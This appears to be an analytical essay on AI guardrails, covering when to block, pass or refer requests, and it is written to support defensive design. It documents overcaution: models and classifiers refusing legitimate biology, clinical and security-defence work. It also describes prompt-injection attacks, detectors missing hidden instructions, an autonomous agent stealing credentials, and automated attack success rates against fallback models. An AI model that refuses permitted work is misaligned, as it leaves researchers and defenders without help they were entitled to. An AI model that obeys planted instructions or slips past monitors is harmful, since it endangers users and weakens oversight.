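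The detectors did worst when instructions hidden in a document changed the main model's task without asking for anything harmful. The two larger detectors missed 69% of these attacks and the smallest missed 97%. When Biswas tried the hidden instructions on two live models, the attacks the detectors had missed worked about as often as the ones they had caught, so the misses weren't limited to weak attacks.

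The 99% figure is partly a result of the set-up. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that got through must have had a very low score. But the missed attacks scored even lower, averaging about 0.001 to 0.007. A doubtful band wide enough to include them would extend almost to zero, where it would also include a great many harmless prompts.

An ordinary calibration test can hide a detector's confident errors on attacks. On documents containing scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of only 6.2 percentage points, but the average was dominated by harmless documents, which outnumbered attacks 778 to 60. On the attacks alone, the error was 90.7 points, which means the detector gave them an average score of about 0.09.

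### Good ranking can still miss most attacks

Even a signal that ranks errors well may catch few of them within limits the operator can accept. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that sort news articles by topic, adding text to the articles to trick the models into choosing the wrong one. These models are not guardrails, but a guardrail that reads untrusted text and reports a probability could fail in the same way.

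On four of the five systems, a tricked answer had lower confidence than an answer to an untouched article 86% to 90% of the time. The researchers then set an alarm to go off on no more than 5% of untouched articles. On the three systems they reached through a provider's interface, the alarm missed 51% to 70% of the answers that a simple false note had changed.

The two results are consistent because the systems were nearly certain about most untouched articles. When an altered article tricks a system into a wrong answer with 80% confidence, that answer therefore ranks below most answers on untouched articles. But the few least confident answers on untouched articles had only 62% to 70% confidence, and the alarm had to be set at that level to keep false alarms down, so an answer with 80% confidence doesn't set it off.

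When the added text was written to make the model sound certain, the alarm missed 99% to 100% of the cases where the text tricked the model. Asking a second model didn't help, because it chose the same wrong topic almost every time.

### Signals from outside the score

Many assistants look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding documents changes a guardrail's verdict when it should not. The study added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and ran five guardrails with and without the passages. Verdicts on the questions changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across guardrails. Verdicts on answers changed in 8.4% of cases.

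Most of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. This was true of 72% of the changes on questions and 64% of the 150 changes on answers that the researchers checked by hand. A guardrail that is usually right has more correct verdicts than wrong ones to change, so some imbalance is expected. Still, one passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and neither longer reasoning nor a prompt adapted to the added documents helped much.

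An operator could check each question with and without the documents and treat a changed verdict as a sign of doubt. This requires a second check of every question, and it misses cases where the guardrail is wrong both times.

Distance from the training data has a different weakness. Biswas trained a classifier to tell the attacks in his original test set from three new kinds, and it did so almost perfectly for all three. Yet the detectors missed at most 14% of one new kind, jailbreaks. A fallback triggered by distance would therefore have started as readily for attacks the detectors handled well as for those they missed.

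Distance also can't reveal a change in what familiar messages mean. Suppose drug dealers adopt a common emoji as a code word. The messages look the same as before, but the correct verdict on some of them has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated such changes in a system that sorts requests to a digital assistant, and noted that they can't be detected from the inputs alone. Recalibrating on newly labelled examples restored most of the accuracy after a small change, but roughly halved the share of requests the system would decide. After a change twice as large, the system declined to decide any.

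Reading the main model's internal activations may not solve this problem. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that internal scores for harmful intent can be lower for jailbreaks that succeed than for those that fail. A monitor that detects harmful intent well on average could therefore be most likely to miss the jailbreaks that succeed.

The best case for an outside signal comes from Microsoft's *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), which trained separate models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict was right. Across 13 safety and security datasets, the predictors still ranked verdicts usefully when tested on a dataset they had not seen. The three guardrails were wrong on 33% to 44% of this difficult material. An operator could reduce the error rate to 15% by keeping only the verdicts that the best predictors rated most likely to be right, but would keep only 37.5%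 to 52% of the verdicts and need a fallback for the rest.

The predictors' probabilities were less reliable than their rankings, with an average calibration error of at least 20.6 percentage points. An operator would therefore need labelled examples from its own traffic to choose a threshold. This method is also closer to deferral than it seems. A guardrail has only two possible verdicts, so a model that predicts that a "safe" verdict is wrong has in effect classified the message as unsafe. The predictor is therefore a second guardrail, and it can make the same mistakes as the first.

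### Training a guardrail to estimate risk

Most guardrails learn from examples labelled safe or unsafe, which does little to teach them to express doubt. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a guardrail to estimate a probability. The guardrail uses the probabilities that the main model assigns to candidate words at the start of an answer to predict the chance that the finished answer will be unsafe. To create each training target, the researchers had a model complete the same opening 16 times and calculated the share of unsafe completions, so 4 unsafe completions gave a target of 25%.

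ProbGuard cut average calibration error by 71.9% compared with the best earlier method. It also cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted and target probabilities, by 79.6%. But the targets came from a judge model that the researchers had trained themselves. If that judge consistently rates some kind of harmful answer as safe, ProbGuard can match the targets closely and still be wrong about those answers.

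The calibration test also used prompts from the same three datasets as the training prompts, so it shows little about how well ProbGuard is calibrated on unfamiliar ones. In a separate test on other datasets, ProbGuard reduced the success rates of six known jailbreaks from 24–62% to at most 1%. This shows that it can catch attacks on new prompts, but doesn't establish that its probabilities remain accurate on those prompts.

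### What theory promises

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner allowed to abstain can keep its error rate low even when an adversary chooses the test inputs. Suppose a pharmacy wants to learn the largest order of tablets it should accept. In its records, every order of up to 20 tablets was harmless and every order of 100 or more was harmful, with nothing in between. Limits of 30 and 90 both fit these records. If many orders for 60 tablets now arrive, the learner abstains, because the two limits give different answers and nothing in the records shows which is right.

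Their algorithm does this in general. It trains one rule on labelled examples, then searches for other rules that agree with the first on those examples but disagree with it on many of the new, unlabelled inputs. It abstains on any input where one of these rules disagrees with the first. With high probability, the share of new inputs it misjudges and the share of training-like inputs it rejects add up to no more than a small number, ε. This bound is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples, so making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many examples.

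However, nothing limits how many unfamiliar inputs the learner can reject, so it may reject all new traffic if that traffic is entirely unlike the training data. The proof also assumes that the correct rule stays the same, which is false in the emoji example, and that the rule is simple relative to the amount of data. Large neural networks are so flexible that the bound guarantees little at realistic amounts of data. Finally, the learner must see a whole batch of inputs before it decides which to reject, but a guardrail has to judge each message as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a check daily on past decisions, which would help with later review but couldn't trigger a fallback in time.

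*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) is less encouraging. Tramèr considers an attacker who makes limited changes to an input, and a detector that may reject the changed input but must classify the original correctly. He proves that if a detector withstands changes up to some size, then a classifier exists that withstands changes half as large without ever rejecting an input.

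To prove this, suppose a detector withstands any ten word replacements, and a message arrives with five words replaced. If the detector gives a verdict, we use it. If it rejects the message, we search every text within five replacements of that message for one the detector accepts. The search will find at least one, because the original message is among those texts. Any text it finds is within ten replacements of the original, so the detector's verdict on it must be correct.

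The search would take far too long to use in practice, but it can help test whether a claim is plausible. Anyone who claims to detect altered inputs is also claiming that they could classify them at half the distance, given enough computing time. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and evaded all of them.

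The two theorems are compatible because the adversary moves at a different time in each. In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, the adversary commits to a batch of inputs before the learner decides which to reject. In Tramèr's, the detector is already fixed when the attacker looks for an input that gets past it. An attacker who can send a live guardrail one message after another is in Tramèr's setting. The guarantees also differ. Goldwasser and colleagues limit the share of errors across a batch, whereas Tramèr requires the detector to withstand every permitted change to an input.

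Neither theorem rules out that the filter's doubt about its own judgment is useful when a message is honest. The pharmacy's customer mixes Hindi and English because that is how she writes, and she hasn't searched for the wording most likely to deceive the filter.

### Selective fallbacks or fixed limits

People who trust the signal favour selective fallbacks, which concentrate effort on cases where the filter is unsure and leave most users alone. Faulkner and colleagues, for example, suggest accepting the verdicts their predictor rates as reliable and sending the rest to a stronger evaluator. Those who distrust the signal favour fixed limits on what the system may do, however confident the filter is. Biswas supplies the main argument for such limits, though he doesn't propose them himself. He expects abstention based on a detector's own confidence to help least where it is needed most, because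 the dangerous misses don't look uncertain.

Hu's results support using confidence to find ordinary mistakes in ordinary English text, but the results from Biswas and from Yao and colleagues are evidence against relying on it to find attacks. A service whose main concern is over-refusal can therefore rely on the guardrail's doubt more than one that expects determined attackers.

Fixed limits also restrict everyone, including users whose requests the filter would have judged correctly. They are reliable only if they don't depend on another uncertain judgment. Anthropic's broad block on biology still needed a classifier to recognise biology, which is easier than recognising a weapons developer but can go wrong. By contrast, if the pharmacy's agent has no permission to make payments, it can't make one, however confident the filter is.

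An operator can find out whether a particular filter's doubt can be trusted by measuring how many of its wrong passes would trigger the fallback. The operator first decides what share of harmless messages the fallback can handle, say 5%, and sets the trigger to send it no more than that. The operator then collects harmful messages that the filter wrongly passed and counts how many set off the trigger. The sample needs to cover the languages and subjects the filter will face, and include messages from attackers who know about the trigger. The operator needs to count attacks separately from other harmful messages, since a good result on one may hide a bad result on the other.

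Suppose the pharmacy collects 200 wrong passes. If 140 of them trigger the fallback, the signal finds most of the filter's dangerous mistakes, and a selective fallback is worth using. If only 12 do, the signal finds hardly more mistakes than choosing 5% of messages at random would, and the pharmacy would do better to limit what its assistant can say about doses.

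## What a wrong block and a wrong pass cost

Suppose the pharmacy knows there is a 1 in 500 chance that its customer is planning harm. It still can't choose a response until it knows how bad each mistake would be and how burdensome a second opinion would be.

### The cost rule

The usual way to combine these numbers goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the general version of his rule given by *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the classifier picks the verdict with the lowest expected loss, but declines to give one if that loss is higher than the fixed loss for declining.

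For a guardrail, let p be the probability that a message is harmful, H the loss from a wrong pass, B the loss from a wrong block, and r the cost of referring the message to a person or a stronger model. Assume for now that the referral always produces the right verdict. The expected losses are:

- passing: p × H
- blocking: (1 − p) × B
- referring: r

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong block (B), 1,000 for a wrong pass (H) and 0.2 for a referral (r), and let p be the probability that a message is harmful. Passing has a lower expected loss than referring when 1,000 × p is below 0.2, which means p is below 0.0002. Blocking has a lower expected loss than referring when 1 − p is below 0.2, which means p is above 0.8. Between those values, the system should refer the message. If the pharmacy's message has a one in 500 chance of being harmful, passing it has an expected loss of 2, blocking it 0.998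 and referring it 0.2.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the case where both errors are equally bad. If a referral is 0.2 times as bad as either error, the system should refer a message when p, the probability that it is harmful, is between 0.2 and 0.8. If a wrong pass is instead 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the lower limit falls from 0.2 to 0.0002 and the upper limit stays at 0.8. An operator who refers only messages with probabilities from, say, 0.3 to 0.7 would therefore pass many that deserve a second look.

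If nobody is available to take referrals, the operator should block when (1 − p) × B is less than p × H, which is when p is above B / (H + B). Here that threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The formula can also be used to find the ratio of H to B that a given threshold implies. An operator who blocks only when p is above 0.05 is treating a wrong pass as 19 times as bad as a wrong block, even if nobody chose that ratio.

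B is the average harm from a wrong block, and rare emergencies can account for most of it. Suppose one harmless customer in 500 is asking about a relative who needs urgent help, and refusing that customer is as bad as a wrong pass. B then rises by 1,000/500 = 2, from 1 to 3, and the threshold for blocking rises from about 0.001 to about 0.003.

### When the probability is only roughly known

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In a medical example from *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the right threshold for a positive diagnosis is one third. Using one third instead of one half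 reduces expected loss by 17.4%. But an overconfident model gives a probability of 23% to patients whose true probability is 40%. It classes them as healthy under either threshold, so the reduction disappears.

For unfamiliar inputs, a guardrail may give only a range for p, such as 0 to 0.01. One way to choose an action is to compare regrets. An action's regret is its expected loss minus that of the best action the operator could have chosen knowing p. The operator finds the largest regret each action could have within the range, then picks the action for which this is smallest. For example, when p is 0.01 and H is 1,000, passing a message has an expected loss of 10. Referring it has an expected loss of 0.2, so the regret of passing it is 9.8.

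| Action | Largest regret, H = 1,000 | Same, referral unavailable | Largest regret, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9.8 | 9.01 | 0 |
| Block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refer | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |

When H is 1,000, referring is the best choice, or blocking if referral is unavailable. When H is 20, passing is best, because even at p = 0.01 its expected loss is no higher than the loss from a referral. With these values of B and r, passing stops being the best choice once H exceeds 40, or 199 if referral is unavailable. The operator can therefore decide many cases without a precise value for H.

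The weakness of this method is that it depends only on the worst point in the range. If most messages of this kind have a p of 0.00001, passing them has an average expected loss of 0.01, and referring them all has a loss 20 times as high. People who use regret to justify caution should have some reason to think the top of the range is realistic.

### Why base rates matter

A guardrail's score isn't the p in the rule, even if the guardrail is well calibrated on its test data, because test sets often contain about as many harmful messages as harmless ones and live traffic doesn't. Suppose a filter is well calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and it gives a message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that the message is harmful. If only one live message in 1,000 is harmful, the odds before reading it are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then gives odds of 9 to 999, so p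 is about 0.009, not 0.9.

The number of harmless messages a filter blocks for each harmful one it catches also depends on the base rate, the share of harmful messages in the traffic. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 out of a million messages are harmful, it catches 900 and wrongly blocks 9,990, or about 11 wrong blocks per catch. If only 10 of the million are harmful, it catches 9 and wrongly blocks about 10,000, or about 1,100 per catch.

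With H at 1,000 and B at 1, a filter that only blocks or passes is worth running if it makes fewer than 1,000 wrong blocks for each correct one. With the same error rates, this filter easily meets that condition at the first base rate and narrowly misses it at the second. Blocking rare harms is therefore justified only if the filter is much more precise or H is much larger.

### How often Fable 5 switched models

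Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented, but the published figures cover flags raised by a working classifier, not cases where a filter doubts its own verdict. At launch, Anthropic reported flags in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests Anthropic meant to stop, so it isn't a rate of wrong blocks, and it averages across users as different as novelists and virologists. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its benchmark suite, mostly science questions.

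*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June, used only harmless multiple-choice exam questions. The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked 8 of 15 on college medicine and none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Fifteen questions per subject give only rough rates, but the pattern fits Anthropic's statement that it had blocked almost all of biology.

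Anthropic reported in August that biology-related switches had fallen by about 85%. We can't tell from that figure how many wrong blocks remain, because a fall from 20% to 3% and a fall from 2% to 0.3% are both cuts of 85%. Anthropic expected the largest gains on everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results.

How much harm a wrong block does depends on what the user gets instead. The testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus supplied the right answer to about 38 of every 100 questions. A user with this fallback on would hardly have noticed the blocks, at least on exam questions, but a developer who left it off would have lost about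 two in five of the correct answers.

The same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result on the firm's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over many subjects can hide a near-total loss in one of them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the September model. Counting tasks that needed a fallback as failures lowered the overall index by about one point, but cut the score on SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks needed a fallback, from 22.90% to 10.69%.

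These comparisons don't show what Fable would have scored without its classifiers. The best evidence for that comes from two models Anthropic released in September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic tested both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long computer tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so chance could explain some of the 5.1-point gap but probably not all of it.

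In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gap comes from tasks on which earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The benchmark doesn't emphasise hacking, so most of those interventions were probably wrong blocks. Anthropic has since refined the safeguards, so the current gap may be smaller.

### Who bears the cost

Wrong blocks fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. LatchBio tests AI models on biological research tasks, and it ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts. The model refused all the long tasks and answered only 7 of 100 items on a therapeutics benchmark. It nearly always refused questions about how viruses escape immunity, where an answer could help an attacker, but it also refused to assess how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused questions about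 zebrafish or mice.

Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. A researcher without a fallback then loses the work already done as well as the answer. The refusal rate also depended on the software that ran the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one program and 16.8% in another, so a single refusal rate for a model can mislead.

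Clinicians lose in a similar way, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic said that healthcare professionals would get more support from Fable 5 on clinical tasks after the August update, which implies that they had been getting less than the model could give. The exam questions on college medicine also suggest this, but neither source includes observations of doctors at work or measurements of how blocked questions affected patients.

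The known figures for less common languages mostly measure missed harm. The guardrail in *HaloGuard 2.0*, for instance, missed far more harmful answers in Hindi than in English, but that doesn't show how often it blocks harmless ones. When an unfamiliar language triggers a fallback, only the people who speak that language bear the consequences.

Security defenders have the best-documented complaint about wrong blocks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a sanctioned competition. Every request was legitimate, yet three language models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, if answers too vague to act on count as refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malicious software.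 No separate guardrail was involved, and newer models may do better.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often pose as security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

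Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into the same problem during a real attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous AI agent stole credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. To reconstruct what the agent had done, the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it first sent to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, according to the company, the guardrails could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

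The team switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. It finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The disclosure doesn't name the blocked models or estimate how long the blocks delayed the work. It advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, and adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Running its own model also kept the stolen credentials in-house, so some companies would want their own model even if no guardrail ever blocked them.

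### When blocked users go elsewhere

Hugging Face's switch is a documented case of a legitimate user leaving for a less guarded tool. It doesn't show how common this is, but it shows a harm that the simple rule leaves out. When a provider loses such users, it can no longer monitor what they do and learns less about its own wrong blocks.

Attackers can leave too, which reduces the benefit of blocking them. If 90% of the harmful users a service blocks get equally good help elsewhere, blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm. The 1,000 in the rule then becomes 100, and the threshold for blocking rises from about 0.001 to about 0.01.

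Much of the disagreement over where broad blocks make sense is about whether blocked users can find a substitute. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5's most dangerous biological help is available nowhere else, few of the people blocked in biology could find one. In cybersecurity, substitutes are often easy to find. For example, Amazon researchers got exploit code from Fable 5 that even a small model could write.

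Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 depend partly on whether a skill is more useful to attackers or defenders. The classifiers allow searching for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more common among attackers. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did. It still blocks more than Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

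### One disaster against many refusals

People who favour broad blocking can accept the defenders' whole complaint and still think the blocks are worth it. Suppose a broad block causes ten million wrong blocks a year, each costing the user a dollar's worth of time, for a total of $10 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the block pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by at least 1 in 100,000. The harm from wrong blocks is unlikely to add up to that of a pandemic, however many users are annoyed, and an operator who waits for proof that the danger is real may not get it until a pandemic has started.

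The arithmetic is correct, but it can justify blocking almost anything. If H is a trillion times B, the rule blocks any message with more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being harmful, and it would be hard to show that even the question about giraffes is safer than that. So the argument needs an estimate of how much a particular block lowers the chance of disaster, as well as a large H. Blocking virology protocols may lower it enough to justify the block, but blocking high-school biology almost certainly doesn't, except as a temporary measure while a company builds a better classifier, which is how Anthropic defended it.

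A wrong block can also do serious harm. Anthropic believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine. If a block delays a treatment by a month, people may die who would otherwise have lived, and nobody will trace their deaths to the classifier.

Most of the numbers needed for this decision haven't been measured. An operator can calculate r from wages and computing bills. But nobody has measured p for ambiguous requests, because reviewers see the same text as the filter and seldom learn what the user intended. Estimating B requires following a sample of wrongly blocked users to find out how many rephrased, gave up or came to harm, and nobody seems to have done this. The share of blocked attackers who succeed elsewhere is also unknown.

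H is the hardest to estimate because the worst outcomes have no past cases to estimate from, and a wrong pass does no harm if the main model then refuses or answers safely. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) found that guardrails which judge only the request greatly increased over-refusal in a model that reads images and text, partly because they ignored how the model would have answered. Some of the blocks counted as catches in a guardrail's statistics therefore prevented no harm.

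*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that doesn't need these figures. The operator sets one limit on the share of harmful items the classifier may decline to judge and another on the share of harmless ones. An algorithm then narrows the range of undecided scores until both limits are met.

Separate ceilings matter because harmful messages are rare. On one dataset, an older method that treated both errors as equally serious and had a single overall limit of 30% made no decision on 73% of the rare class. Ceilings are easier to set than H because an operator knows how many cases its reviewers can handle. But choosing them is still a value judgment, because it decides how many harmless people must wait so that the system can examine one more harmful message.

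### Trusted access

Verifying a user changes p for everything that user sends. Under the rule, it counts as referring the person once instead of referring each message. If a check costs as much as 100 wrong blocks and the user goes on to send 2,000 messages, the check adds 0.05 of a wrong block per message, a quarter of the referral cost in the example. Verification also provides evidence that a message can't contain. Campbell and colleagues found that models distrust a user's own claim to be authorised, and an attacker can type the same claim. A provider that has checked the user's identity and employer doesn't have to rely on that claim.

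Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards. It had enrolled its first participants by September, but paddo reports that it accepts only organisations in the United States. In September Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 to a similar programme for cybersecurity and meanwhile recommended Opus 5 to defenders whose work Fable 5.1 blocks. Companies without direct access to Mythos 5.1 can still get some of the benefit through Claude Security, which uses the model to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs. Claude Security is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers.

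These programmes help established institutions most. A student, a clinic in a poor country or an independent security researcher may have good reasons for a request but no organisation to vouch for them. Defenders in Hugging Face's position also need access before the attack begins. Verification lowers p without lowering H. An employee who misuses a vetted laboratory's account, or a thief who steals its password, can do more damage than they could with an ordinary account.

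## How attackers use each fallback

Most customers who trigger the pharmacy's fallback do so by accident, because of how they write, but an attacker can trigger it on purpose. What the attacker gains depends on which fallback the operator chose and whom the attacker wants to harm.

### Malicious users and outsiders

A malicious user wants help that the system should withhold, like a pharmacy customer who is planning a poisoning. An outsider uses prompt injection to attack somebody else's agent without ever talking to it, and the victim is the agent's user. For example, if the pharmacy's ordering agent reads a web page with a planted instruction, it might send customers' records to a stranger. The outsider doesn't need to pick a victim. Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes threatens every agent that summarises it.

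Switching to a weaker model helps against malicious users, because the weaker model can provide less information about the dangerous subject. It does little against outsiders who plant instructions in documents, because they usually want something any model can do, such as forwarding a message or deleting a file. Stopping them depends on detecting that the instructions didn't come from the user, and the weaker model may be worse at this than the original.

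A model can do well against one kind of attacker and badly against the other. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it resisted prompt injection about as well as or better than Opus 5 in every reported test. But when it worked as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

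The classifiers that trigger Anthropic's switch to another model are mainly meant to stop malicious users, but text that an outsider planted can also set them off. The model that takes over then has to resist the outsider.

### Attacks on Fable 5.1 and its substitutes

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, breaks down prompt-injection results by which model answered. In every test, a flag from a working classifier triggered the fallback, usually to the older Opus 4.8. The tests didn't cover outages or uncertain filter verdicts.

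The security firm Gray Swan ran two of the tests on coding agents with an automated attacker called Shade. It trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave Shade 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the newer ones. For the harder test, Gray Swan trained Shade longer and on more varied attacks. A third test used Shade on 14 scenarios where the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface.

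Anthropic built the browser test, which has 110 environments with ten attempts at each. Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, drawn from public competitions. The results below are for Fable 5.1 without any added protection against prompt injection. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentages that Anthropic reports.

| Test | Share answered by a substitute | Attacks that succeeded after a switch | Attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself |
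|---|---|---|---|
| First coding test | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Harder coding test | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 23% | 0.06% (1 of 1,653) | 0.07% (4 of 5,471) |

In both coding tests, every successful attack came through the substitute. In the browser test, 20 of the 21 successful attacks after a switch were against Opus 4.8 and one was against Opus 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the switch made no visible difference.

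The high rates in the coding tests don't predict what ordinary users will face. Shade had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A real outsider seldom knows how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic also checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found they were all in scenarios where little harm was possible.

The share of requests that went to a substitute is also far above normal. In the first coding test, 95% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8, whereas Anthropic reported flags in fewer than 5% of sessions when the original Fable 5 launched in June. The models and units differ, but the gap is large enough to show that ordinary traffic is a poor guide to which model will face an attack. An operator who tested only Fable 5.1's resistance would have missed the model that received most of the requests.

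### The selection problem

The classifier chose which requests to switch, so Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 didn't face the same attacks. This may be part of why Fable 5.1 appeared to resist prompt injection much better in these results.

Suppose the main model and its substitute are equally resistant to attacks. Half of the attacks are strong and succeed 20% of the time against either model, and the other half are weak and never succeed. If the classifier flags all the strong attacks and none of the weak ones, the substitute will fail against 20% of the attacks it receives and the main model will never fail. Switching models will then look dangerous, even though it doesn't change how often attacks succeed.

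Something similar may have happened in the coding tests. The cybersecurity classifier might be more likely to flag strong attacks than weak ones, or it might flag the scenarios that are easiest to attack. The numbers of direct answers are also less reassuring than they seem. With 200 attempts per scenario, the 369 direct answers could have come from as few as two of the 40 scenarios, and the 2,826 from as few as 15.

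How the testers developed the attacks could also have put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage. Shade trained against earlier Claude models, and the browser attacks came from testing against Opus 4.7, the version just before Opus 4.8. Attacks that exploit a weakness in one model may work better on its close relatives than on a newer model. This would make the comparison less fair, but the danger would still be real because outsiders have also had longer to practise on older models.

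On Gray Swan's benchmark, the mix of attacks that reached the substitute model could hide a weakness in it. About half of the coding attempts led to a switch to the substitute, compared with fewer than 10% of those involving computer use or other tools. Yet most of the successful attacks were in computer use. The substitute therefore faced mainly coding attacks, which rarely worked on this benchmark, so it could have had a low failure rate even if it was less resistant than the original model to each kind of attack.

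It is also hard to conclude much from five successes in about 7,100 attempts. The benchmark's result for the original Fable 5 is more informative, because attacks succeeded more often and 60% of attempts involved a model switch. The success rate was 1.13% after a switch and 1.43% without one. This is evidence against the idea that switching always weakens an agent, although these attacks, unlike Shade's, were fixed in advance.

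Other tests of Opus 4.8 suggest that selection isn't the whole explanation. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's May tests, browser attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 on an earlier Gray Swan test. Opus 4.8 is probably less resistant than the newer models, at least to attackers who adapt, but the Fable 5.1 figures can't show by how much.

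To measure the difference, testers would have to run the same flagged attacks against both models with switching turned off. But most of the successful attacks in the coding and browser tests went through Opus 4.8, whether because it was weaker or because it received the stronger attacks, so people defending an agent already know where to add protection.

### What added probes achieved

Anthropic repeated the tests with prompt-injection probes, which inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. The probes look for planted instructions instead of dangerous subjects, and they protect the agent whichever model is answering.

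In the first coding test, the probes cut Shade's overall success rate against Fable 5.1 and its substitute from 9.26% to 2.05%. In the harder test, they cut it from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest rate for any model tested with probes. Both rates fell by more than three quarters, but the probes don't make an agent safe from an outsider who can keep trying. In the harder test, at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. In computer use, where only two of 2,800 attempts had worked, the probes made no difference.

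For the browser test, Anthropic added auto mode, which combines the probes that check incoming material with the classifier that judges an agent's proposed actions. An attack has to get past both. With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. One attack against the original Fable 5 did, after a switch to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Anthropic applications still sent Fable 5.2's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 after the model's release in November. The results for Fable 5.1 therefore remain relevant, although changes to the classifiers may have altered how often agents switch.

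### Choosing a substitute that resists both attackers

A substitute model should be weak in the flagged subject and at least as resistant to planted instructions as the model it replaces. A model can meet one requirement without meeting the other, so an operator has to test for both.

A less powerful model can meet the second requirement. Claude Sonnet 5, from the tier below Opus, resisted the coding attacks better than the larger models. With reasoning on and no probes, 0.3% of attempts against it succeeded in the first test and 19.47% in the harder one. Before using it as a substitute, Anthropic would still have to find out how much it could help a malicious hacker.

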